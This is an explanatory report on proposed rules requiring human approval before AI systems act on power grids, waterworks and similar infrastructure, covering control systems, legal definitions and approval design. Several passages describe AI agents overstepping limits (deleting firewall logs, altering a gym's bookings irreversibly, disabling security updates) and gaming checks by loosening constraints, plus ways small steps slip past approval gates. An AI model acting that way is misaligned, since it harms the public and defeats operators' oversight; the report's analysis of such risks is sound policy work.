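# AI systems that act on critical infrastructure without human approval of each action: definitions, risks and enforcement

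## How infrastructure is controlled and what the rule would cover

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm safety, health, security or the economy. Power grids, waterworks, railways and pipelines are the usual examples, though legal lists differ. Computers already run much of the machinery in these systems, and AI systems can now operate computers. Some AI governance proposals would therefore impose a rule that no AI system may plan and carry out a physically consequential action against critical infrastructure unless a person has approved it beforehand.

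How much such a rule would change depends on how water works and substations operate today. Much of the control there is already automatic.

### From the operator's screen to the pump

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual arrangement. For example, an operator at a water works who wants more chlorine in the water enters a new set point, the value that the process should hold, on the control-room screen. A control server sends the set point over the plant's network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors or breakers. The PLC compares the set point with the latest reading from a chlorine sensor and speeds up the dosing pump.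 It continues to adjust the pump as the sensor takes new readings, which appear on the operator's screen.

To open a circuit breaker at a substation, an operator sends a command from a control centre that is perhaps many miles away. The command travels by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a controller on the site, which operates the breaker. The operator sees the result when the control centre next polls the site for data, which might be every 5 seconds or every 60.

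Opening a breaker and changing a chlorine set point are both cyber-physical actions, meaning digital commands that change a physical process. The breaker opens once, but after the set point changes, the pump keeps adjusting for as long as the new set point is in effect, and the operator does not approve each adjustment. A requirement to approve each action is therefore clear for the breaker, but for the chlorine the rule has to define whether the action is the set point change or every pump adjustment.

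A control loop is a cycle of measuring and correcting. It runs continuously, repeating at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to keep to that timing reliably. Protective relays also act without a person. They disconnect electrical equipment when they detect a fault, and they usually have local programming that lets them do this without an instruction from the control centre. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites add safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors and logic and bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep these systems independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls does not disable the protection.

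Requiring a person's approval for every action by a relay or control loop would make infrastructure more dangerous, so a workable rule has to distinguish these devices from the AI systems it targets.

### How OT differs from office IT

Office IT manages data, so its main concerns are confidentiality and integrity. OT controls physical things, so human safety comes first and protection of the process second. An IT department can reboot a malfunctioning server, but a plant often cannot reboot equipment without stopping production and may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Many older OT systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection.

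These differences limit what anyone can add to a control system. NIST's guide describes any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and an approval step would have to meet the same standard. It would also have to work with old controllers that have little spare memory or computing power.

OT was once isolated and ran on its own specialised hardware and protocols. Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links have been replacing those, which makes the equipment cheaper to connect and easier to reach. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other government agencies issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance places predictive machine-learning models mostly at the level of equipment and plant supervision. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents, typically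 work on the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer that plants push data out to the AI system and give it no lasting connection back in. If a plant does allow such a connection, software on the business network may be able to reach the plant's equipment.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a control interface. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, lists what sets agents apart: they work towards loosely specified goals, make long-term plans, and can sometimes create further agents for parts of the task. The agencies warn that an agent given a goal such as "Minimise downtime for this server" might switch off security updates to avoid reboots.

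A relay cannot surprise its owner in this way. According to *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, the difference is that an engineer can fix a relay's settings, or even the weights of a trained neural network, then test and seal that version before anyone uses it. An agent has no fixed version to test, because what it does on a given run depends on what it has just read, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it has handed work to.

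Zhang and colleagues give an example from grid scheduling. When no schedule satisfies all the limits on the network, a conventional solver stops and a human dispatcher decides which limit to loosen. An agent could loosen a limit itself, without authorization, and solve the altered problem. A later check might find no violation because it would test the schedule against the loosened limit. This is a prediction, not an observed failure, and Zhang and colleagues note that the few prototypes in the energy field run in a feedback loop with a simulator rather than a real system.

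They also point out a mismatch central to the proposed rule. Grid operators authorise individual actions, such as a switching order or a setting value, while people give an agent a goal and leave it to choose, order and coordinate the actions, which is what "orchestration" means. Zhang and colleagues would adapt authorisation to the agent by approving goals and limits in advance. A per-action rule would instead keep authorisation at the level of the action and make the agent stop for approval each time.

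Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, distinguish agents from traditional automation by their discretion. Traditional automation carries out responses that people chose in advance, while an agent weighs the context and selects among several permissible responses. This distinction does not depend on speed, so a relay that trips in milliseconds is still automation.

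That seems a better boundary than the term "AI" alone. The nine-agency guidance counts some ordinary PLC programs and a class of safety instrumented systems as AI systems that do not use machine learning. A rule for "AI systems" that used such a broad definition would cover protections that have to run without a person.

### Approval and permission

"Authorisation" has two meanings in this field. In computer-crime law it means the system owner's consent to someone accessing or using the system, or more plainly, permission. In writing on human oversight it often means a person's decision to let an AI system carry out an action, or more plainly, approval.

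An agent can have the right to take an action that no human has approved. An owner typically gives an agent an account with certain rights, and the agent keeps them until somebody withdraws them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat these rights as a matter of identity and privilege, and list mandatory human approval as a separate control. They describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

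Four invented cases at a utility show the combinations:

- The utility's own agent has an account on the control system and proposes a higher chlorine dose. The shift operator agrees, and the agent makes the change. It has both permission and approval.
- The same agent, with the same account, raises the dose at night without asking. It has permission but no approval.
- An intruder runs an agent on a stolen account. The agent asks the intruder whether to open a breaker, and the intruder says yes. A person has approved the action, but the owner has given no permission.
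- The intruder tells the agent to cause a blackout and goes to bed. The agent picks the breakers and opens them, with neither approval nor permission.

In the third case, the intruder could satisfy the one-sentence version of the rule, read literally, by approving each action. A usable rule has to specify whose approval counts, presumably that of someone the system's owner has put in charge of the action. Existing law on computer intrusion may already cover the third case, but it fits the second poorly because the owner let the agent in.

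The fourth combination can arise without anyone intending harm. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier or later than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. Only a place in a gym class was at stake, but an agent doing a legitimate task at a utility could likewise exceed both its user's wishes and the owner's limits.

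### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. Part of this vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (in the loop), robots that a human oversees and can override (on the loop), and robots that need no human input (out of the loop). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces other parts of the vocabulary to aviation, where the human's role is to prevent accidental harm, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used as training data.

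The phrase "in the loop" has so many origins that its meaning has become loose. The EU's expert group on AI defined it as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A person who could intervene but never did would seem to meet that definition.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer definitions that suit a legal rule better, because they depend on cause and effect:

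- A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. The person is a gate.
- A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. The person is a switch.

Out of the loop, as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, puts it, means that humans are absent from the process altogether.

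Baum and Laux compare a computer that acts only once a human approves with one that acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator does nothing, for example because they are asleep, the first computer waits and the second acts. An older scale of automation ranks these as neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux regard them as different in kind. Under their definition, a human whose sign-off is required is still in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become and whether or not it does any good.

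They also describe a person who sets limits before the system runs and does not watch it afterwards. They count this as a form of being on the loop. This arrangement corresponds to standing approval, which a person gives in advance for a class of actions within stated limits.

One plant can contain all of these arrangements, so calling a whole plant "human in the loop" means little unless the decision is named. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) suggests full automation for balancing electrical load within milliseconds, a human on the loop for predictive maintenance, and a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure. The operator at the water works is in the loop for the chlorine set point and at most on the loop for each movement of the pump.

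### The rule's four elements

The proposed rule requires a human in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, for every action it covers. The rule is one sentence with four parts, each of which leaves a question unresolved.

- Action: the AI system does something with a serious physical effect. Opening a breaker qualifies and reading a sensor does not. A change to a PLC's program that has no effect until next week is harder to place.
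- Target: the action affects critical infrastructure. A utility's pumps are an easy case, and its billing system is a doubtful one.
- Autonomy: the AI system plans the action and carries it out. A model that only advises an operator, who then enters the command, appears to fall outside, although the legal tests of autonomy are less tidy than that.
- Approval: no suitable person has approved this particular action before it happens. Standing approval would not be enough under the strict wording, however carefully somebody had drawn the limits.

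The rule also covers an operator whose own AI goes wrong, although the word "against" suggests an attack. A dangerous dose of chlorine does the same harm whether an intruder's agent or the utility's agent ordered it. A utility can comply by building an approval step into its control system and showing an inspector that it works. Attackers won't comply, so for them the rule can only prohibit the act and penalize it, or serve as a reason to require AI developers to make their models refuse.

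No statute appears to use this report's full definition. The EU's AI Act comes close where operators use AI themselves. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, electricity, water, gas and heating, and requires designs that people can oversee, but does not prohibit fully automated operation. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies come closer in substance, though their advice is voluntary. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

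## Which actions and which targets count

Whether the rule protects a particular waterworks depends on which legal definition of critical infrastructure it uses, and the definitions in force differ considerably.

### Three definitions of critical infrastructure

In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, enacted in 2001, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. It has no list of assets and no minimum size, so whether a system counts depends on a judgement about consequences for the nation. Officials have interpreted the term broadly. According to an issue brief from Auburn University (2025), thirty years of broadening have made it much less useful for setting priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical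 Infrastructure* still lists defining and identifying such systems among the enduring concerns for Congress.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 defines critical infrastructure as any asset or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive's duties apply to a narrower group, the "critical entities" that each member state had to identify by 17 July 2026. An entity qualifies only if an incident there would significantly disrupt essential services. To decide this, the state considers how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and long a disruption could be, how large an area it could affect, and whether users have alternatives.

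Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, in the version the Australian Government (2026) published in June, defines critical infrastructure mostly by numerical thresholds and lists. A utility's water system counts if it serves at least 100,000 water connections or 100,000 sewerage connections. Public transport counts if it can handle 5 million journeys a month, and a hospital counts if it has a general intensive care unit. The Act names 20 ports. The government can also add or exempt particular assets.

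Three hypothetical targets show how far these approaches differ: a waterworks with 5,000 connections, a cloud data centre, and a fleet of 80,000 home batteries that one company controls remotely. Each battery can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts, so the fleet has a capacity of 400 megawatts (MW).

| Target | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small water works | Probably outside, as its loss would not debilitate the nation | Listed category; the member state decides | Outside, unless the government adds it |
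| Cloud data centre | Inside if enough depends on it | Listed category, but exempt from the directive's main duties | Depends on who its customers are |
| Home-battery fleet | Arguable | Listed category; the member state decides | Unclear |

The EU criteria take account of isolation, so a small water works might qualify as a critical entity if it is the only one on an island, when a suburban works of the same size would not. Yet the pumps at both seem to meet the directive's definition of critical *infrastructure*, because people cannot do without drinking water. A rule would therefore cover both works if it used that definition, but might cover neither if it used the list of critical *entities*. Australia's threshold of 100,000 connections measures importance to the country, but it is a poor measure of danger, since an overdose of chlorine does as much harm to each person who drinks it in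 a small town as in Sydney.

In Australia, a data centre counts as critical infrastructure if its main use is to store or process "business critical data" for a government body or the operator of another critical asset, and the provider knows this. Two identical buildings can therefore have different legal status. For a rule about physical actions, what the servers do matters more. If an agent shuts down a server that hosts a shop's website, there is no serious physical effect, but shutting down a server that runs a utility's control software could stop the utility from controlling its pumps.

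The battery fleet is the hardest case. Australia's Act covers large electricity networks and certain "electricity generation stations", and a fleet of batteries is not clearly either. AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, noted in its submission to the *Independent Review of Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2025) that the Act does not define a generation station. AEMO expects fleets of home devices under shared control to become the country's largest power plants. In North America, the grid reliability body NERC sets security standards for the high-voltage system. According to NERC's *Cyber Security for Distributed Energy Resources and DER Aggregators* (2022), those standards generally do not apply to equipment on the local distribution network, where home batteries are.

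Some in the industry have not seen small devices as a serious risk. The Australian Energy Council (2021), which represents energy companies, argued that generation is less vulnerable than the network because an attacker would have to hit many generators at once, each with different technology. It thought the worst result would be rolling power cuts, not a widespread blackout. That argument seems sound for separately run generators, but it does not apply to 80,000 batteries that share a control system. The Australian Energy Regulator identified this weakness, warning that compromised remote control by aggregators, the companies that run such fleets, could cause broader disruption.

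The UK plans to regulate fleets by size. Under *Large load controllers*, a government policy paper updated in March 2026, cybersecurity law would cover any company that can control 300 MW or more of smart appliances, counted by the manufacturers' ratings. The hypothetical fleet would be covered, but a fleet of 50,000 such batteries would not, because it totals only 250 MW. The House of Commons considered amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

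The UK test is more usable for an approval rule than the American one because a company can work out its rated capacity before it sends any command. But size is a good test only where the danger comes from size, as it does with batteries. For water treatment, the rule would work better if it covered equipment by its function, however few customers the plant serves.

The rule also has to say which parts of a covered utility it protects. Australia's definition of a "critical component" would help. It covers any part whose absence, damage or compromise, in the operator's assessment, would prevent the asset from working properly or could cause it significant damage. A dosing pump would qualify and a billing system probably would not. The drawback is that operators would decide how many approval steps they need, and those who dislike the steps would have a reason to choose too few.

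### Three tests for a consequential action

A rule can define consequential actions by the type of command, the harm it causes, or the harm that was foreseeable when the AI system sent it.

A test by type of command lists the commands that count, such as opening a breaker, changing a chemical set point or loading a new program onto a PLC. Software can apply the test by reading the command. The test also covers a program change that has no effect until next week, because loading the program is on the list. But the same command can be trivial or disastrous depending on the state of the plant. Opening a breaker does nothing if the line is already dead, but causes an emergency if the line is a hospital's only supply. A list will also miss indirect routes. If an agent recalibrates a chlorine sensor so that it reads low, the PLC will raise the dose without any change to the set point.

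A test based on harm caused would cover the sensor case, because it applies however the harm came about. Legislators use such thresholds, as California did in its AI law SB 53, and they suit courts, which judge events afterward. An approval gate, the technical step that blocks an action until a valid approval is present, can't use them because it has to classify the command before anyone knows the result. A harm test also misses errors that happen to cause no harm. If an agent opens the wrong breaker and a second line carries the load, the operator would still want to know. The EU directive avoids this gap by defining an "incident" to include events that only have the potential to disrupt a service significantly.

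The remaining test is foreseeable harm, which takes account of the state of the plant and can be judged in advance. A gate could run each proposed breaker operation through a simulation of the grid and ask for approval if any customer would lose power. It would allow the operation on the dead line and hold the hospital's for approval. But the gate would miss any harm the simulation failed to predict, and Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure is prone to failures that no model anticipated, because small disturbances can spread through connected systems and grow. Electricity and communications networks often spread them. Legislators would also have to say who must foresee the harm. If it is the agent, then the agent decides whether it needs permission, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring approval.

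The most practical rule would probably require approval by default for listed types of command. A simulation separate from the agent could then be used to exempt harmless commands and to identify unlisted ones that are dangerous enough to need approval. Any harm caused would still affect the penalties.

### What counts as one action

"Each action" could mean anything from a single network message to an operation lasting months.

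- **A packet** is one message on the network. Software can count packets easily, but a person who sees one has almost nothing to judge. One command may take several, and most packets on a control network only carry readings.
- **A set point change** or a single breaker operation is what a human operator would recognise as a decision.
- **A switching sequence** is a series of operations in a fixed order. To isolate a power line for repairs, engineers first open the breaker and then the isolator, a simpler switch that is not built to interrupt a heavy current. In the reverse order, the isolator can produce a dangerous arc. The safety of each step depends on the steps before it.
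- **A campaign** is everything done towards one goal, such as keeping a town's water within its limits all summer, or blacking out a region. A per-action rule is meant to prevent approval at this level.

The unit also depends on where the gate is. When the battery company tells its whole fleet to charge at full power, it may send one instruction from its control centre, which reaches 80,000 homes as separate 5-kilowatt commands. A gate in each home would register only a small domestic change, so detecting the full 400 MW change would require a gate at the control centre.

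### Sixteen small changes

The same problem arises over time. Suppose the small water works keeps chlorine at 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L) and must keep it between 0.2 and 4.0. An agent manages the set point and needs a person's approval only for changes larger than 0.3 mg/L, because engineers at the works regard smaller ones as routine.

Samples from the far end of the network come back low in chlorine. The agent raises the set point by 0.2, which needs no approval. Water takes 24 hours to get there, so an hour later the far end still reads low, and the agent adds another 0.2. It repeats this every hour. After *n* changes the set point is 1.0 + 0.2*n*:

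| Changes made | Set point (mg/L) | Largest single change | Approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.2 | No |
| 15 | 4.0 | 0.2 | No |
| 16 | 4.2 | 0.2 | No |

After 16 hours the works is sending out water above its chlorine limit, and the gate has never required human approval. The agent caused this by failing to allow for the delay, not through bad intent. An agent told to save chlorine could cause the opposite problem faster, since five cuts of 0.2 would bring the set point to zero and end disinfection.

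Lowering the threshold does not help much. If the works required approval for changes above 0.15, an agent moving in steps of 0.1 would still pass 4.0 without approval on its 31st change. The rise would take longer, but staff would have to approve more harmless changes.

Abolishing the threshold might not help either. A person who receives 16 separate requests, each to raise chlorine by 0.2 because the far end is low, could reasonably agree to every one. They could see the mistake only if the requests showed the total change so far, or at least the time since the first increase. So a person who reviews each action individually can still miss a danger that exists only in the series.

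### Repairs and what they cost

A **cumulative limit** adds up the changes. Suppose the works requires approval once the net change within 24 hours would exceed 0.6 mg/L. The agent gets to 1.6, and the gate stops its fourth change. However, an agent that rises by 0.6 a day will stay within the limit and reach 4.0 after five days. The works can prevent this by measuring from the last value a person approved instead of from yesterday's value. It must also apply the limit per set point, not per agent, or three agents could each use a separate allowance. A cumulative limit requires some record-keeping and causes some interruptions when conditions really are changing, for instance in a heatwave.

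A **state-based limit** is based on where the process would end up, regardless of the size of the step. If any set point outside 0.5 to 2.0 requires approval, the gate stops the sixth increase, which would take chlorine to 2.2. This is simple for one variable but harder when variables interact. Chlorine disinfects less well in more alkaline water, so the chlorine and acidity settings could each be within range but together leave the water unsafe. On a power grid, whether a breaker is safe to open depends on which other lines are in service, so the gate would need an up-to-date model of the network. Engineers have to build and maintain these models, and the gate depends on the sensors that feed them.

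State-based limits also create a new kind of consequential action, because an agent could loosen the limits themselves, like the scheduling agent in Zhang and colleagues' example. The rule has to cover changes to limits, alarm levels and the gate's own settings, even though these changes don't directly operate a pump.

With **approval of a sequence**, the agent submits its whole plan and a person approves it once. For the water works, the plan might be to raise chlorine by 0.2, wait 24 hours for a new sample from the far end, and repeat at most twice. A person reading the original plan of hourly increases would have a good chance of noticing that it left no time for the water to arrive. The approach suits switching sequences, which engineers can write out beforehand. It is less suitable for an agent that bases each step on the last result, because the agent may not know its later steps. If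 the plan allows for many branches, the person is approving something close to a policy, which differs little from standing approval. A strict gate would cancel the approval at any departure from the plan, which could leave equipment halfway through a sequence.

These repairs work better together. For a process like dosing, state-based limits seem the most important, and the cumulative limit is easy to add. Approving the sequence suits switching. All of these repairs need a person to set limits beforehand, which Sharma and Pursiainen treat as a separate form of oversight, the "human in command". The strict rule depends on this work but does not mention it.

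### Reconnaissance, stolen credentials and disconnection

Reconnaissance means finding out how a system is built and what it is doing. Reading a sensor falls outside the rule because a control centre that polls a site every 5 seconds makes 17,280 readings a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Active scanning of a network falls under the rule because it can make some older controllers freeze. Laws on security incidents cover more than a rule on physical actions would. Australia's Act, for example, counts an effect on the confidentiality of information about an asset as a "relevant impact", the same term it uses for effects on the asset's availability.

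Stealing an operator's password has no physical effect either. The issue is whether the agent had permission, which computer-crime law is better suited to address. The rule plainly covers using the password to open a breaker. A legislature could extend the rule to preparation, so that it applied before an attacker's agent reached any equipment. It would then need to exempt work done with the owner's permission, because a security tester's agent may do many of the same things.

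Defensive disconnection is harder to classify, because the agent is trying to help. An agent that detects an intruder might cut the data link to a pumping station, or stop the pumps altogether. Stopping the pumps counts under any test. Cutting the link leaves the local PLC running on its last set point, but the operators can no longer see or correct it. Loss of control can be harmful in itself. In a hypothetical case from the UK government, malware disables the systems of a company that controls 500 MW of demand, and demand falls suddenly across the country. A defender's agent that shut down the same systems could presumably have the same effect.

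Disconnecting a system as a precaution can cause harm, even when people make the decision. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company itself shut the pipeline as a precaution, and fuel shortages followed. Disconnection should therefore count as a consequential action if it stops a physical process or leaves operators unable to control one. The argument for letting an agent disconnect a system without approval is that an intruder may do more damage while the agent waits. The strength of that argument depends partly on whether the operator can undo the disconnection.

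### Reversibility

An action is reversible, in the sense that matters here, if the operator can notice a mistake and restore the earlier state before serious harm occurs:

time to notice + time to restore < time to harm

The definitions of critical infrastructure already contain something similar. US policy is that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and "manageable", and the EU criteria include how long a disruption lasts.

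Reversing a command does not necessarily reverse its effect. The water works can reset its chlorine set point in a second, but it cannot recall water it has already pumped out. If it pumps 100 cubic metres an hour, the set point has just reached 4.2, and staff rely on samples from the far end, they will learn of the excess after about 24 hours, when 2,400 cubic metres have gone out. If a working sensor at the outlet alerts them within a minute, less than two cubic metres will have gone out. Whether the same command is reversible therefore depends on the monitoring.

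Reversibility helps determine how much oversight an action needs. If staff will notice a change and can undo it in time, the AI system could make it unless someone vetoes it, and approval in advance could be reserved for other actions. But reversibility should not replace the tests of consequence, because some reversible actions are still harmful. For example, a ten-minute power cut can harm someone on a ventilator without a battery. People will also tend to overestimate how quickly they can restore a system that they have never had to restore.

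Some actions damage only the operator's ability to recover. If an agent deletes the only backup of a PLC's program, the pump that the PLC controls keeps running, so a test based on immediate physical effect would allow the deletion without approval. The deletion should still require approval because it makes every later mistake with that PLC harder to undo.

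## When a system counts as acting without a human

The proposed rule applies only when an AI system acts without a human. Legislators could borrow from several existing definitions, which disagree. Under a US weapons policy, a system counts as acting without a human if nobody has to step in after switching it on. Under AI laws in California and New York, it counts if human oversight was not "meaningful". Yazdinejad and colleagues, who write about cyber defence, count a system if it chose its own response. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts systems into levels.

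### Five cases

Five cases show how much the choice matters. Three are old and involve no AI, but wording written for AI may cover them anyway.

- **A protective relay** detects a fault on a power line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second.
- **Stuxnet** was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the people who wrote Stuxnet built its instructions in. It compared the PLCs it reached with a stored description of its target, and where they matched, it changed the centrifuges' speeds while operators saw normal readings.
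- **Industroyer** was malware that cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. Intruders had already broken into the grid company's network and set a start time. At that time the malware sent pre-programmed commands to open breakers at a substation.
- **A phased agent** works for a utility and restores power to a district after a storm. The job takes 40 switching operations in three phases: isolating damaged lines, re-energising the substation and reconnecting customers. A supervisor approves each phase before it starts, and the agent chooses and performs the operations.
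- **A single-approval agent** does the same job, but the supervisor approves only the goal, at the start.

The last two are hypothetical. Attackers can divide the work in the same way. In an espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people approved only the main steps.

The table applies the key phrase of each definition and ignores, for now, the limits on who and what each document covers.

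| Case | No further intervention after activation | No meaningful oversight | Chooses its response without real-time approval | NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Yes | Arguable | No | 0 |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Probably | No | 0 |
| Industroyer | Yes | Arguable | No | 0 |
| Phased agent | No, unless each phase is a new activation | Depends on what the supervisor reviews | Yes, within each phase | 3 |
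| Single-approval agent | Yes | Probably, unless someone watches | Yes | 3 or 4 |

No two columns agree, and the only case that could count as autonomous under all four is the single-approval agent.

### No further intervention after activation

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human is "on the loop", meaning that an operator is watching and could override it.

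The directive does not govern any of the five cases. It excludes both systems that are not weapons and "cyberspace capabilities", so it apparently would not apply even if the US military used an AI agent to open an enemy's breakers. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already excluded systems for cyberspace operations.

The 2023 wording may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month, concerned that a rapid revision could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. CSIS would extend the definition to the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it, and treat that chain as a weapon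 system in its own right. This would bring the definition closer to the orchestration that the infrastructure rule is about. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update and notes that the definitions have spread into mainstream debate, which is a reason to expect legislators in other fields to copy them.

A law that copied only the words about further intervention would cover far too many systems. It would include protective relays, which open breakers without human approval and may go untouched for years after engineers put them into service. Requiring approval for those actions would be dangerous. The law would also cover the malware Stuxnet and Industroyer, which may be welcome.

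Exemptions could solve this, and the directive has some. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against attacks too urgent or numerous to handle otherwise, provided the systems fire only at equipment. An infrastructure rule could similarly exempt relays, control loops and safety instrumented systems by name.

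Copying the whole definition, including the word "select", gives a different result. Under the directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, which can include fire-and-forget missiles. Industroyer was therefore semi-autonomous because people had chosen the substation in advance, and the relay is semi-autonomous because engineers chose its breaker. The storm agents choose their own breakers, so they are autonomous. Stuxnet is harder to classify. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target, but a particular model of tank as only a class of targets. Stuxnet's stored description might have fitted one plant or any plant built the same way.

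"Activated" is also ambiguous. The supervisor's approval of the second phase could count as a further intervention, in which case the phased agent is not autonomous, or as a new activation, in which case the agent is autonomous in each of its three phases. A rule could avoid this problem by defining activation as the start of a single listed command, but it would then be a per-action rule.

### No meaningful oversight

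California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law places duties on the developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not prohibit any action by an AI system. It uses the absence of human oversight to define one of the risks that developers must manage.

According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

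- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engages in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from using models internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

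The definition does not mention critical infrastructure, though Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives an orchestrated attack on power grids as an example of what it might include. Its thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Stuxnet, which broke a set of centrifuges, and Industroyer, which blacked out part of a city for an hour, probably would not have met either threshold, even if a frontier model had run the attacks.

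The utility's own agent is even further from the definition. If it mistakenly re-energises a line that a repair crew is working on, that is not a cyberattack and probably not one of the listed crimes. The incident could still count if the agent had evaded its user's control. SB 53 also requires a report when a developer's loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury to even one person. An agent that makes a fatal error while staying within its instructions would seem to meet neither condition.

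The definitions section of SB 53 defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack". Industroyer shows why "meaningful" is hard to apply. Its operators chose the target, the time and the commands, but if nobody was watching when the breakers opened, nobody supervised the conduct itself. For the phased agent, supervision might count as meaningful if the supervisor spent 20 minutes studying a diagram of the network, but not if they only clicked on a message that phase two was ready.

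The definition lists oversight, intervention and supervision as alternatives, so the natural reading is that conduct qualifies only if all three are missing. One meaningful intervention could therefore exclude an attack from the definition, even if the AI system did everything else alone.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, shows that New York and California differ mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days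 in California. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's cap is $1 million per violation.

An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act was broader, covering a model that "acts with limited human intervention" and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Three approvals for 40 operations is limited intervention on most readings, but it is hard to call that no meaningful oversight. The draft also listed a model autonomously doing something other than what its user requested as a possible safety incident. That wording fits an operator's agent that goes wrong, but would not cover an attacker's agent that does exactly what the attacker asked.

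Under SB 53, the developer assesses the risks of its own models, so it is the first to judge whether oversight is meaningful. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, among the provisions that legislators removed to address opposition. A developer that overestimates how closely its customers watch their agents will therefore face little outside checking, unless it makes false or misleading public statements that were not reasonable and in good faith.

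### Choosing among responses

Yazdinejad and colleagues define agentic cyber defence by three conditions. The system must have discretion to choose among responses, which they treat as the difference between agents and automation. Its actions must have operational consequences or consequences in other domains. It must also act without real-time human authorisation, within limits that people set when they designed it. They explicitly exclude deterministic playbooks (fixed lists of responses to known events), rule-based isolation of parts of a network, and platforms that require human confirmation.

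Their definition covers only defensive systems, but a legislature could remove the word "defensive." The definition would then cover both storm agents, because approving a phase is different from approving each response in real time. It would not cover the relay, so the rule would not need a list of exemptions to exclude it.

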